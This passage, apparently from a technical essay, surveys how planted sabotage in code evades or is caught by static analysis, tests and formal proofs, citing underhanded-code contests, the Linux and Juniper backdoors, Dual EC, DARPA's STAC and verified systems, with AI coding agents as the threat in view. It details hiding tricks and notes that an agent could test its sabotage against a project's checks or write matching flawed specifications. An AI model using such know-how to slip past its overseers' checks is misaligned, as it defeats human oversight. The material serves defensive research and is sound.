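Whether a sound analyzer reports any of this depends on its settings. Under the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, NaN is a legitimate result and the program continues. Eva can treat NaN as an error, and with that setting it should raise an alarm wherever one might arise. An owner whose program makes decisions by comparing measurements should therefore add "no NaN" to the list of forbidden errors. This setting causes more false alarms, because the analyzer then has to prove that no floating-point calculation can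 produce a NaN. Type checking would not find these entries, because NaN has the same type as any other floating-point number. An information-flow check would not find them either.

Ghislain Lemaur's entry, a runner-up, broke two properties in succession. A log message of the right length overflows by two bytes into a neighbouring field, which holds the exponent 2. The new exponent is so close to 2 that the log still prints it as 2.0, but raising a negative number to that power gives NaN. As in the 2009 winner, the overflow stays inside one structure, so some analyzers might allow it. An analyzer that allowed the write but tracked its effect could still raise an alarm about the NaN.

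### Tricks that break no general rule

Six of the eight ideas in the table break a general rule about memory, types or undefined behaviour. That would be good news for a defender if the winners were typical.

None of the six runners-up in the 2009 Underhanded C Contest depends on a memory error. In one, a function compares a character with the digit 0 instead of the null character that ends a string. Another reuses a loop counter without resetting it to zero, and in a third, any text after the first 80 characters of a comment becomes a new luggage record. All three tricks are valid C. An analyzer might still have flagged Gunnar Larson's entry, because the published code reserves one byte too few for a string, but that mistake is unrelated to the trick.

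Some of the 2015 runners-up are similar. Stephen Oman's program divides each count by the length of the scan, which it calculates from the start and end times. If someone sets the clock back during the scan, the length is negative, which makes all the counts negative, and the test for "too different" never succeeds. The program checks that the length is not zero, so there is no run-time error to find. A short extra property, that no count is ever negative, would expose the problem, but only if the analyzer assumed that the clock could give any time.

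The 2014 task shows that checking one well-chosen property can expose many different tricks. The program was supposed to read a user's post and account without changing either. The winner, Karen Pease, used macros, which are pieces of text that the compiler pastes into the code, to turn what looks like one call to the audit routine into three. Others swapped two arguments, misplaced an operator or sorted the user's list of contacts. A rule that this function may not change the post or the account would expose most of the entries that the Underhanded C Contest describes. It would miss two programs that took several seconds longer to process posts under surveillance. Noninterference, as usually defined, would also miss them because it ignores timing.

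### Wheeler's count of 40 vote-counting programs

The only systematic measurement covers an older contest, the Obfuscated V Contest, which Daniel Horn ran in 2004. It inspired Craver's contest, and Craver himself entered it. Entrants wrote C or C++ programs that appeared to count votes correctly but did not. Wheeler went through all the published entries in April 2020. One contained no attack, which left 40.

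Five familiar tricks accounted for 25 of the 40:

| Trick | Entries |
|---|---|
| Misuse of macros | 9 |
| Confusing l with 1, or O with 0 | 7 |
| Reading or writing outside an array | 5 |
| Code hidden in a comment | 2 |
| Using = for == | 2 |

Wheeler then chose five simple countermeasures. Programmers would have to avoid most macros and any names that look like numbers. They would also have to use an editor that colors comments, along with a tool that stops code from following a comment on the same line. The project would turn on many of GCC's warnings and run the program with AddressSanitizer, which checks for memory errors. Together, the five caught 30 of the entries, or 75%. GCC should also have caught an entry that uses misleading indentation to hide what a loop repeats, but the compiler had a defect that suppressed the warning, which Wheeler reported.

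Of the other nine entries, Wheeler judged that six would make a reviewer suspicious. Of the remaining three, one initializes only part of an array, another converts an array of large numbers to the wrong type, and the third checks twice for "n" where it should check for "n" and "N". Wheeler believes that more compiler warnings could catch such mistakes.

The 75% is a weaker result than it looks. Wheeler chose the countermeasures after studying the entries, and defends this by saying the aim was only to show that simple measures can often work. Wheeler did not have time to run AddressSanitizer on every program and instead recorded what it should find. The results for the rules about macros and names are also judgments about what a reviewer or a future tool would catch. Wheeler reports actual runs on all 40 entries only for GCC, which gave a relevant warning for 15 of them, by a count of the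 detailed table.

Wheeler did not try a sound analyzer. Going by the descriptions of the entries, about seven contain an error that such a tool looks for: five access memory outside an array, one uses a value before setting it, and one depends on an undefined order of operations. Most of the others add votes to the wrong total, or fail to add them, using only valid operations. Checking the entries against a specification would catch far more of them, because nearly all would violate a requirement that each vote raise the chosen candidate's total by one and leave the other totals unchanged.

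Travis Fisher's source code is correct. The harm comes from a compiler option that redefines a standard function, so a prover given only the source would check a different program from the one that gets compiled.

Wheeler says that good tests would also have exposed 31 of the 40 entries, because they always give wrong answers for some votes. The other nine were supposed to give wrong answers only on election day. A careful saboteur would avoid errors that tests can easily catch, so the nine are probably a better model of real sabotage.

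Wheeler also reports that the contest's own explanations of four entries were wrong, misleading or inconsistent with the code, although the organizer knew that the programs were malicious and had an idea why. Wheeler found the tricks easier to spot after reading more of them and suggests training human reviewers on such examples. But the entries were ordered roughly from hardest to easiest, which could explain the improvement.

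### The attempt on the Linux kernel

In 2003, a year before the first contest, someone tried to backdoor the Linux kernel with a line that used = in place of == and would have given its caller root access.

The line never reached the official kernel. The attacker had put it into a secondary copy of the code on another server. Before any code analysis caught it, a developer noticed that the change had no record of approval in that copy and was missing from the main one.

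A run-time-error analysis would not have caught the line, because setting a number to 0 is a valid operation. A rule against assignments inside conditions would have blocked it. Wheeler notes that the extra parentheses, which silence GCC's warning, are supposed to prompt reviewers to look more closely, but that works only if they do. The line would also have failed a more specific check that only the few functions whose job is to change a program's user account write to the field that stores it. This property is easy to state and covers every other way of writing the same backdoor into that field.

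### What contests can and cannot prove

One good entry proves that short, readable code can hide harm from a competent reader. The contests cannot show how often this would work, because the judges knew that every program was malicious and had no innocent programs to compare. Nobody can therefore calculate how many tricks a reviewer would normally miss or how many honest programs a reviewer would wrongly reject. The same gap affects Wheeler's countermeasures. Many of the 40 programs drew GCC warnings unrelated to the trick, which Wheeler rightly did not count as detections, but nobody has measured how many such warnings a reviewer would have to read in ordinary code.

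Craver's website also shows only some of the entries: the winners, the runners-up and a few others. Wheeler asked for the full set but had not received it by the time of his report. Judges prefer original ideas, while a real saboteur might use an unoriginal one that works. The programs are also small. A large project has more places to hide sabotage, although it also gives the reviewer more tests and more old code for comparison.

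The entries give an optimistic picture of static analysis in particular, because entrants were trying to fool people. A buffer overflow suits a contest because it passes for an honest mistake, and entrants were not penalized for bugs that Eva would report. If the rules had required a clean report from Eva, entrants would have had to avoid overflows and would probably have submitted more programs like the 2009 runners-up. The DARPA companies adapted in this way when they stopped using triggers that IFT exposed. A high detection rate on old contest entries would therefore be weak evidence that static analysis can catch sabotage by an AI agent that can run the analyzer before it submits its code.

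Wheeler quotes the organizer of a 2015 JavaScript contest, who said that more than one entrant had put a link to Stack Overflow, a popular question-and-answer site, in a comment above the harmful code. The organizer admitted that code was easier to skip when it had a good comment above it. The Solidity contests led to changes in the language. Many winners of the Underhanded Crypto Contest exploited cryptographic weaknesses that only a specialist would recognize.

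Wheeler recommends keeping some countermeasures secret so that an attacker cannot prepare for all of them. That makes sense for bug finders and style rules, though they are hard to hide from an agent with access to the project's settings. A sound analysis doesn't need secrecy for the properties it covers. The 2015 entrants found many ways to produce a NaN, and a single rule against NaN applies to all of these and to any that nobody submitted. No comparable rule exists for the 2009 luggage programs unless someone specifies which records a search should return.

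## Harmful code that contains no error an analyzer looks for

Like the 2009 luggage programs, some sabotage contains no run-time error, type error or forbidden flow of secrets for a sound analysis to find. A defender can usually catch such code by stating one more property to check, but some properties are much harder to write and check than others. A one-line property is enough to expose a missing permission check, while a weak random number generator can be much harder to expose because the weakness may depend on a number that only the saboteur knows.

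### Hidden triggers

Tests can easily miss hidden behavior that depends on a trigger. Suppose a program misbehaves only when an eight-byte field in its input has one particular value. The field has 2⁶⁴ possible values, so a machine that tested a billion per second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

A sound analyzer can check the hidden code without being given the value that triggers it, because its interval for the field covers every value the field can hold. It can't rule out that the test for the trigger succeeds, so it analyzes the hidden code like any other code and raises an alarm if that code reads outside an array or sends a labelled secret to the Internet. A more elaborate trigger doesn't help the saboteur, because the analyzer follows both branches when it can't determine whether a test succeeds.

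The same applies to time bombs. Veracode suggests finding them by checking every call that reads the clock. A sound analyzer treats the date like any other input, but someone has to specify the range of each input. If they fix the clock at today's date, the analyzer will treat code set to start next year as code that never runs.

The analyzer can flag hidden code only for what it does, not for being hidden. *Demonstrating the Absence of Malice in Commodity Software* (Fraser, 2015) describes Noiz2, a video game app from a later round of the DARPA programme that tested IFT. Noiz2 searches the local network for other players for 30 seconds. A trigger extends the search to eight hours, long enough for the user to carry the phone into a private network. The attackers had spread the malicious code over 30 to 40 places in the program. A flow policy that allows the short search would presumably allow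 the long one too, so the defender would have to limit how long a search can last.

### Missing permission checks and other wrong results

The backup app that swapped digits in phone numbers produced a wrong result using only valid operations. The wrong result most useful to an attacker is often access that a permission check should have denied.

A faulty check of this kind appeared in 2006 in the X.Org server, which draws the windows on many Linux machines. The server often ran with root privileges, even when an ordinary user had started it, so only root should have been able to choose where it loaded extra modules from. Part of the check should have called a function and compared the result with zero, but the programmer left out the parentheses after the function's name, so the code compared the function's address with zero. Since that address is never zero, the check always succeeded,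 and any user could run their own code as root. Veracode thought this was probably an honest error but saw "no way to be certain."

Comparing a function's address with zero is valid C, so an analysis that looks for run-time errors has nothing to report. The bug finder Coverity did catch the fault, because a comparison that always gives the same answer looks like a mistake. If the author had left out the check, Coverity would have had no odd line to flag.

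To catch both versions, the owner could specify that the server uses a module location supplied by a user only if that user is root or the server has no special privileges. Frama-C accepts such conditions as annotations in the code and tries to prove them at that point, much as it tries to prove that an array index is valid. The proof fails if the check is wrong, missing or placed where the program can bypass it.

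### Hidden credentials and functions

In their 2007 Veracode talk, Chris Wysopal and Chris Eng sort backdoors in legitimate programs into four groups. The table gives a case of each from the talk and adds a property that would expose it.

| Group | Case | Property that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Special credentials | InterBase, a database, accepted a fixed user name and password | Only an administrator can create an account |
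| Hidden functions | A tampered copy of WordPress, which runs websites, let visitors run commands on the server | Data from a web request never reaches a function that runs commands |
| Unintended network activity | A tampered copy of Etomite, which also runs websites, emailed the server's location to a fixed address | The program sends email only to addresses in its settings |
| Manipulated security values | The attempt on the Linux kernel in 2003 | Only certain functions write to the field that stores a program's user |

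An information-flow analysis can check the second and third properties if it can handle the language. Both tampered programs were written in PHP and used eval, which many analyzers ignore. Checking the fourth property requires only a search for every write to the field, including writes through pointers.

InterBase added the secret account to its own database each time it started, so the login check could work as intended and still let an intruder in. Checking the reasonable and obvious property that nobody logs in without a valid account and password would therefore not catch the backdoor. The property also has to cover how accounts are created.

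Wysopal and Eng suggest simpler searches, such as for fixed strings that a program compares with its input, or for network functions in a program that should work offline. An author who knows these bug-finding rules can avoid triggering them, but they are still worth running because many of the real backdoors in the talk were crude. One web application gave administrator access to anyone who sent a parameter called "backdoor" with the value "secret".

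The InterBase account went unnoticed for more than seven years, until Borland published the source code. By contrast, people found a backdoor in the security tool TCP Wrappers within 12 hours, one in OpenSSH within two days and the one in WordPress within a week. Veracode concludes that backdoors in source code may be found quickly, while those in compiled programs often take years to find. The three quick discoveries all involved tampered copies of well-known downloads, which people could compare with the originals. Code from an AI agent normally arrives as source, which helps, but new code has no clean original to compare it with.

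### Weak cryptography

Cryptographic code can follow a published standard exactly and still be insecure. The best-known example is Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST standardized in 2006. Programs use such generators to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers may be able to read the encrypted messages.

Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible. The standard specifies two points, P and Q. If the generator's secret state is s, it outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ and uses the x-coordinate of sP as its next state. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out what happens if someone knows a number d for which P = dQ:

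d · (sQ) = s · (dQ) = sP

Someone who knows d can work out the next state from the output, and from that every later number. Whoever chose P and Q could have done so in a way that let them know d. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency had planted the weakness. NIST withdrew its support for Dual EC the following year.

The number d, which lets anyone who knows it predict Dual EC's output, appears nowhere in the program. The code is equally correct whether or not anyone knows d, so no analysis of the program can determine whether it contains a backdoor. A tool can only enforce a rule that people adopted because they suspected one, such as a ban on Dual EC.

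In December 2015, Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its firewalls. One change added a fixed administrator password that looked like a leftover debugging string. The other let an attacker decrypt private network connections. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues later analyzed the released software to find out how this second change worked. ScreenOS already used the Dual EC random number generator with Juniper's own value for the constant Q, and in 2012 someone replaced that value with another. Juniper had said that a second generator would hide Dual EC's output from attackers by processing it, but the two generators shared a loop counter, so by default the second one never ran.

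Replacing one constant with another breaks no rule about memory, types or the flow of secrets. A defender could have required that Q match an approved value, which is trivial to check, or that all random output come from the second generator. An interval analysis should also have shown that the body of the second generator's loop was unreachable with the default settings. But unreachable code is not an error, so someone would have had to ask why it was there.

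Weak cryptography can also arise by accident, and in one case a warning about memory helped to cause it. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed two lines from its copy of the OpenSSL encryption library because a memory-checking tool had warned about uninitialized data. One of those lines also fed real randomness into the random number generator. Without it, the generator's output varied only with the program's process number, which normally had at most 32,768 values. An attacker could therefore try every possible key, since there were only about 32,768 for a given type and length of key on a given kind of machine. The fault remained until May 2008.

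The change had improved the program by the standards of a run-time-error analysis. An information-flow analysis might have helped, because it could have listed what can influence a new key, and the system's source of randomness would have been missing from the list. But a sound analysis lists every possible influence, so finding randomness on the list would not prove that enough of it reaches the key.

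The Underhanded Crypto Contest, which began in 2014, asked for cryptographic code or designs that look secure but hide a weakness. If the weakness is in the design, proving that the code matches the design won't reveal it. Proof tools for cryptography, such as EasyCrypt, can show that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving some well-studied problem, but a cryptographer still has to define what counts as breaking it. Most projects would do better to forbid new cryptographic code and allow only certain calls to a trusted library. An ordinary rule checker can enforce this policy.

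### Excessive use of time or memory

A program can give the right answer and still cause harm by taking too long or using too much memory. The University of Maryland's *Sound Over- & Under-Approximations of Complexity & Information Security (SOUCIS)* (2018) describes attacks that can cripple services that are "nonetheless correct."

In 2011 security researchers showed that a single web request could keep servers busy for minutes. Many web languages stored the request's fields in a hash table, which spreads entries over many slots so the program can find each one quickly. If an attacker chooses entries that all land in the same slot, the program has to search through a growing list. Adding n entries can then take about n²/2 comparisons (five billion for 100,000 entries) instead of about n. Raytheon BBN Technologies' *Developing Algorithms that Leak or Explode in Complexity (DALEC)* (2019)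 reports that a small test program of this kind took 1.4 seconds to process ordinary input and 42 seconds to process hostile input of the same size.

The missing property is an upper limit on time or memory for every input up to a given size. Sound tools can prove such limits for some programs. AbsInt, for example, sells a tool that calculates a safe upper limit on the running time of embedded software. Aircraft code suits this because its loops usually have fixed limits. Ordinary programs are harder, so the Maryland team combined two methods. Its tool NumInv adds a counter to the program, runs it on sample inputs and infers a candidate formula for the running time. A static verifier then tries to prove the formula for all inputs. If the formula is wrong, the verifier supplies a counterexample, and NumInv infers a new one.

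The owner has to decide what limit is acceptable. A limit on the main program alone might not be enough, because a saboteur could slow down a rarely used function that matters in an emergency.

### Leaks through timing

Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that an attacker could learn secret cryptographic keys by measuring how long calculations took. Such a leak is called a side channel because it reveals the secret through something other than the program's normal output. *Human on the loop Automation SSVs* mentions a later case in which hackers used a timing attack on a key stored in the Xbox 360's processor to forge an authentication code and load their own software.

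The property is noninterference with time added. If T(l, h) is the running time with public input l and secret input h, then

T(l, h₁) = T(l, h₂) for all l, h₁ and h₂.

Blazer, another tool from the Maryland project, can prove this for some Java programs. It groups a program's possible runs according to public data and calculates the fewest and most instructions a run in each group can execute. If these two numbers are close and depend only on public data, the secret cannot noticeably affect the time. Otherwise, Blazer looks for a difference that depends on the secret and reports any it finds as a possible attack.

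Cryptographers often use a stricter rule that is easier to check. It forbids secrets from influencing which instructions a program executes or which memory addresses it uses. An information-flow checker can enforce this by rejecting every condition and array index labeled High. Programmers have to write the code in an unusual style to comply, so the rule suits small cryptographic routines better than whole applications.

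An instruction count only approximates running time. Java programs, for instance, usually run with a just-in-time compiler, which speeds up the parts that run most often. Brennan, Rosner and Bultan show in *JIT Leaks* that this can create a timing leak when some inputs are more common than others. A proof about the program's instructions would not cover such a leak.

### DARPA's STAC programme

The best evidence on whether people can find planted flaws of these last two kinds comes from STAC, a four-year DARPA programme that began in April 2015. DARPA's *STAC* explains that type-safe languages do nothing to prevent these flaws, and that attackers would turn to them as memory errors became harder to exploit.

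Two companies, CyberPoint and Raytheon BBN, wrote Java programs with hidden flaws. Seven research teams, mostly from universities, built new analysis tools to find the flaws. A control team of skilled analysts from Two Six Labs worked on the same programs with existing tools. Another company ran the tests. The teams received compiled programs and answered questions such as whether an attacker could learn a certain secret within a fixed number of attempts. Many programs came in two versions, with and without the flaw. DARPA has since released the programs publicly.

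Two Six Labs' *Baselining Algorithmic and Side-Channel Issues with Challenges Exploitation (BASIC)* (2019) reports the control team's results. The team got 71% of the questions right in the second round. In later rounds it did as follows:

| Round | Questions answered | Correct | Compared with the research teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 39 | 90% | Second highest |
| Fifth, before teams conferred | 28 | 71% | Second highest |
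| Sixth, before teams conferred | 38 | 89% | Highest |
| Seventh | 60 | 77% | Below the research teams' joint answers |

The control team's only static analysis was to decompile the programs and read the resulting source code. Otherwise it ran, measured and altered the programs. In the sixth round, more than halfway through the programme, it still beat every team that had a new tool.

The control team's 77% accuracy in the last round overstates how well it detected flaws. Half of the 60 questions concerned a real flaw, so always answering "no flaw" would have scored 50%. The team was right on all 30 questions where there was no real flaw, but on only 16 of the 30 where there was one. Of its 43 "no flaw" answers, 13 were wrong, and that error rate matters more than overall accuracy to a defender who has to decide whether to accept a program.

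The research teams did better in the last round, when they worked together. But CyberPoint International's *Complexity and Side-Channel Adversarial Integrated Defects (CASCAID)* (2019) argues that the two sides were more evenly matched than the scores suggest. The control team lost two questions because it misunderstood the wording. Of CyberPoint's other questions, the research teams did better on one and the control team on two. The research teams had a clearer lead on Raytheon BBN's programs, though.

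Raytheon BBN Technologies, one of the two groups that wrote the flaws, found that those causing excessive use of time or memory were the easiest to plant and to detect, while side channels tended to be difficult to detect. CyberPoint, the other group, twice used a known weakness in how a program encrypted its messages, and every team missed it both times. The teams had concentrated on code that handled the secret directly. They correctly judged the repaired versions to be safe, but only because they had never noticed the weakness, so some of their correct answers are little evidence of their skill.

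In another program, the sizes of certain messages revealed a secret. The control team and some other teams found the suspicious code but dismissed it when they saw that the messages on the network were all the same size. They overlooked that a participant could see the messages before encryption hid the difference. Only the University of Utah's team answered correctly, and CyberPoint International suspects that this team never looked at the message sizes.

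Some of the attackers' work failed too. Timing leaks were fragile, and one disappeared when the programme moved to a newer version of Java, because a library function had become faster. The attackers also kept adding flaws by accident. Since a team needed to find only one flaw per question, it could often score with an accidental one without looking for the planted one. CyberPoint called these accidents its "greatest enemy." Accidental flaws also make this kind of sabotage easy to deny, and according to Raytheon BBN, the teams often questioned whether a flaw was intentional.

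At least one resource flaw did violate a standard property. In one of CyberPoint's programs, an integer overflow could defeat a limit on disk space, and no team found it in the third or fourth round. Java doesn't treat such an overflow as an error, but an analyzer that does, as Eva can for C, should raise an alarm on similar code.

STAC tested what teams could do with Java tools still under development, not with a finished sound analyzer, so its results may understate what a mature tool could do on smaller or simpler code. The University of Utah's *Space/Time Analysis for Cybersecurity (STAC)* (2021) reports that its team was one of the few to rely on static analysis alone. Much of the code in the STAC programs runs only when a library calls it. The analyzer missed those calls if it skipped the libraries, but got lost in the libraries' own code if it followed them. A coarser method worked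 but gave less information. The Maryland team tried three existing tools for tracking information flow and found significant limitations in each.

### Who thinks of the property?

Checking the right property would have exposed nearly every case here. Dual EC is an exception, because its backdoor depends on what someone knows, not on the code. Timing is a partial exception, because a proof covers only the machine it assumes. For the other cases, someone still has to think of the property before the sabotage gets through, which limits how much this helps in practice.

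Fraser, who managed research programmes at DARPA, says it is hard to say with confidence that "I have thought of all the possible malicious scenarios". Fraser's slides give the example of a US project to build a secure computer and mail system between 1987 and 1992. The project's formal methods, including mostly manual proofs, uncovered only 68% of the security flaws that people eventually found. Fraser attributes the gap to properties that the formal model left out. The project's security goals, Fraser adds, were probably much easier to describe than those for a modern phone.

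One of the later Trojans in Fraser's slides is an app that records the tones for joining a conference call and replays them. It secretly adds tones that dial the attacker's phone first, so that the attacker can intercept the call. A reviewer who knows this trick can easily write a rule that the app must replay exactly the tones it recorded. A reviewer who had never heard of the trick would probably have worried about the microphone or the contact list instead.

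Fraser also points out that a defender has one advantage, because the attacker has to hand over the program without knowing which analyses it must get past. An AI agent that can run all of a project's checks doesn't face this uncertainty. The project's owner can restore some of that uncertainty by reading the finished code, asking what harm it could do, and adding properties to check that the agent had no chance to test against.

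The owner can also describe the correct results and require a proof that the program produces them. This would expose the swapped digits and the extra tones even if nobody had anticipated that kind of sabotage. It would not catch a slow program or a timing leak unless the description also constrained the program's timing.

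## Proving that the program does what it should

A specification is a written, checkable statement of what a particular program should do. A program is functionally correct if it computes the results its specification requires. The main way to prove functional correctness is deductive verification, which turns the program and its specification into logical formulas. If all the formulas are true, the program meets the specification on every run.

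### How a program becomes a set of formulas

Tony Hoare published the basic rules in 1969. They describe a piece of code C by a precondition P, which must hold before the code runs, and a postcondition Q, which the code then guarantees:

{P} C {Q}

The rule for assignments works backward. Q holds after x := e if Q, with every x replaced by e, holds before it. For example, i ≤ 10 holds after i := i + 1 if i + 1 ≤ 10 holds before it. A tool can apply this rule line by line from the end of a function to its beginning, following both branches of every "if". This leaves a formula that contains no program code.

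The tool can't determine how many passes a loop will make, so the author also supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and still true after each one. Eva's intervals are simple invariants that it calculates automatically. An invariant for functional correctness usually has to relate several variables, so a person or an AI agent has to write it.

### A sorting function

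Suppose an owner wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a first attempt at the specification might look like this:

```
method sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures ordered(r)
```

The word "ensures" marks a postcondition. The owner defines ordered(r) to mean that r[j] ≤ r[k] for any two positions j < k in r. Even a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this postcondition, since an empty list has no two positions to compare. The verifier would correctly accept that function.

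A second postcondition closes the gap:

```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

A multiset records how many times each value occurs, so this line means that the output is a rearrangement of the input. A list of whole numbers has exactly one ordered rearrangement. The two lines together therefore determine the output, and a saboteur can't change any number in it.

Here is a program that meets the full specification. It takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into a list that is already in order:

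```
method insert(x: int, t: seq<int>) returns (u: seq<int>)
  requires ordered(t)
  ensures ordered(u)
  ensures multiset(u) == multiset(t) + multiset{x}

method sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures ordered(r)
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
{
  r := [];
  var i := 0;
  while i < |s|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |s|
    invariant ordered(r)
    invariant multiset(r) == multiset(s[..i])
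  {
    r := insert(s[i], r);
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The word "requires" marks a precondition, |s| is the length of s, and s[..i] is its first i elements. The body of insert is left out here. Dafny verifies it separately and relies only on its conditions when it checks sort. For sort, the verifier has to prove the following:

| Point in the program | What must hold | Why it does |
|---|---|---|
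| Before the first pass | r is ordered and contains the first 0 elements of s | r is empty |
| At the call to insert | s[i] exists and r is ordered | The loop's test and the invariants |
| After each pass | The new r is ordered and contains the first i + 1 elements of s | The postconditions of insert |
| After the loop | r is ordered and contains all of s | The loop stops only when i equals the length of s |
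| Throughout | The loop eventually stops | The length of s minus i falls by 1 on each pass and never goes below 0 |

Dafny sends such formulas to a solver called Z3, which searches for values that would make a formula false. If Z3 proves there are none, the formula holds. If it finds some or stops without an answer, Dafny reports an error, even though the program may be correct. The author then has to add a hint. In this example, the hint might be that the first i + 1 elements of s are the first i followed by s[i]. In a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Coq, the author writes a proof, often with automated help, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

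An untrusted author can write the function body, the invariants and the hints, because the verifier checks all of them. A false invariant only makes the proof fail. The verifier cannot check that the postconditions describe what the owner wants, or that unverified callers will satisfy the preconditions. The owner therefore has to trust the specification instead of the code. This is worthwhile for sorting, because the specification needs only two postconditions and a definition, however complex the algorithm is.

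Even here, the specification doesn't limit running time. If the program were sorting bids by price instead of sorting plain numbers, it could also put equal bids in any order, unless the owner added a rule for ties.

### seL4 and its list of assumptions

The best-known verified program is the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. The original proof, from 2009, covered about 8,700 lines of C and showed that the code always follows an abstract description of the kernel's behaviour. The proof also rules out buffer overflows and the other undefined behaviour that Astrée and Eva look for. On some processors it now extends to the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

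seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what must still be right. The proofs take about 340 lines of ARM assembly code on trust, as well as about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. They assume that the hardware works as the model predicts and that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. Devices that write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or well behaved, because one of them could overwrite the kernel. The treatment of virtual memory depends partly on conditions that the team worked out by hand, and the proof checker would not notice if they had missed one. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing.

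A defender can use the list to decide where to look. A saboteur who changed what the verified C code does would have to break the proof, alter the specification or stay within whatever freedom the specification leaves. The other places to hide sabotage are the hardware, certain device drivers and the roughly 1,540 lines of unverified kernel code, which are few enough for a careful reviewer to read. However, seL4 warns that users may expect behaviour that none of the proved properties captures.

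### CompCert under random testing

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the code it generates behaves like the source program. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it alongside ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs without undefined behaviour, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the results. If one compiler disagrees with the majority, it probably has a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the system underlying Clang.

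They also found bugs in CompCert. Six were in the front end, which the proof did not yet cover. One of these made the compiled program treat −1 as greater than 0. Two more arose because the formal model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the proof, though valid for the model, did not hold for the real processor. This caused no harm because the next tool in the chain rejected the oversized numbers.

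The proof did cover the part of CompCert that optimizes programs, and Yang and colleagues found no bugs there after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in that part. Csmith generates its test programs at random, so it is no substitute for a clever attacker, but the result is still strong evidence that a proof removes errors from the code it covers.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

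Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several servers, which is notoriously difficult to program. Over more than eight months of reading and testing, they found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
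|---|---|---|
| The shim layer, unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A line break inside a request to Verdi could make the server run a second command |
| The specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the server to carry out the same request twice |
| The verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |
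| The protocols, which the proofs covered | 0 | |

The code at these boundaries was usually only a few hundred lines long. In one borderline case among the 11 shim-layer bugs, a function generated from verified code crashed because it ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not consider. By comparison, one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system.

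The specification bugs are the most instructive about sabotage. IronFleet's server ignored repeated requests, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the proof still succeeded. If the requests were payments, a saboteur could have used the same change to charge customers twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover this, and added a comment saying so. Experts on both sides therefore disagreed about what the specification should have guaranteed.

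The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. The program tested whether a message had arrived and then, inside that branch, asserted that the message was not empty. This assertion could never fail. It should have checked the photo that belonged with the message instead.

The build tool's bug was worse in principle, because it accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. Packaging the prover with the wrong libraries was enough to trigger it. Fonseca and colleagues note that faults in verification tools matter even more when the programmer is an adversary.

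They also explain why verification protects so well against honest mistakes. A verified component can fail only if an error in the code is matched by one in the specification or the verifier, which seldom happens by accident. A saboteur who writes both the code and the specification can create matching errors on purpose, so the protection depends on the two having different authors.

### AI agents that write proofs

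Until recently, the main obstacle was the labour of writing proofs. AI models have greatly reduced that labour, but their success depends on how much of the work someone has already done.

DafnyBench is a collection of 782 Dafny programs. The model receives each program with its specification and only has to add the invariants and hints. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that the best single-model result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. In *AxDafny* (2026), Breen, Letson and colleagues reached 92.7% with a system that repeatedly repairs its proofs using the verifier's error messages.

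*A benchmark for vericoding* also tested a harder task, writing both the code and the proof from a formal specification. The models solved 82.2% of these tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 26.8% in Lean. These figures count a task as solved if any tested model solved it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model, GPT-5, solved 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. The models probably did worse in Verus than in Dafny because Verus makes the author deal with machine-level details such as overflow. Models have improved a good deal since then, so these numbers are best used to compare the tasks and languages.

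The rates are far lower when the model starts from an English description and must also write the specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 687 Rust programming problems. Its system, which divides the work among seven agents running on Claude Opus 4.7, produced an acceptable specification, program and proof in 7.79% of attempts. The best earlier result it cites is 5.51%, from GPT-5.5, but the two systems had different budgets.

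Some recent projects are much larger than these exercises. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote a collection of security software in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for verification, and the prover settled 49,280 formulas about it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Anthropic says such work used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects.

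Formal proof now takes less work in mathematics too. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says that around 45% of them came with Lean code, though it also gives the number as 290, which would be 40%. OpenAI thus attached machine-checkable material to hundreds of new results at once, whereas formalizing a single major theorem used to take a team.

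### Proofs of nothing much

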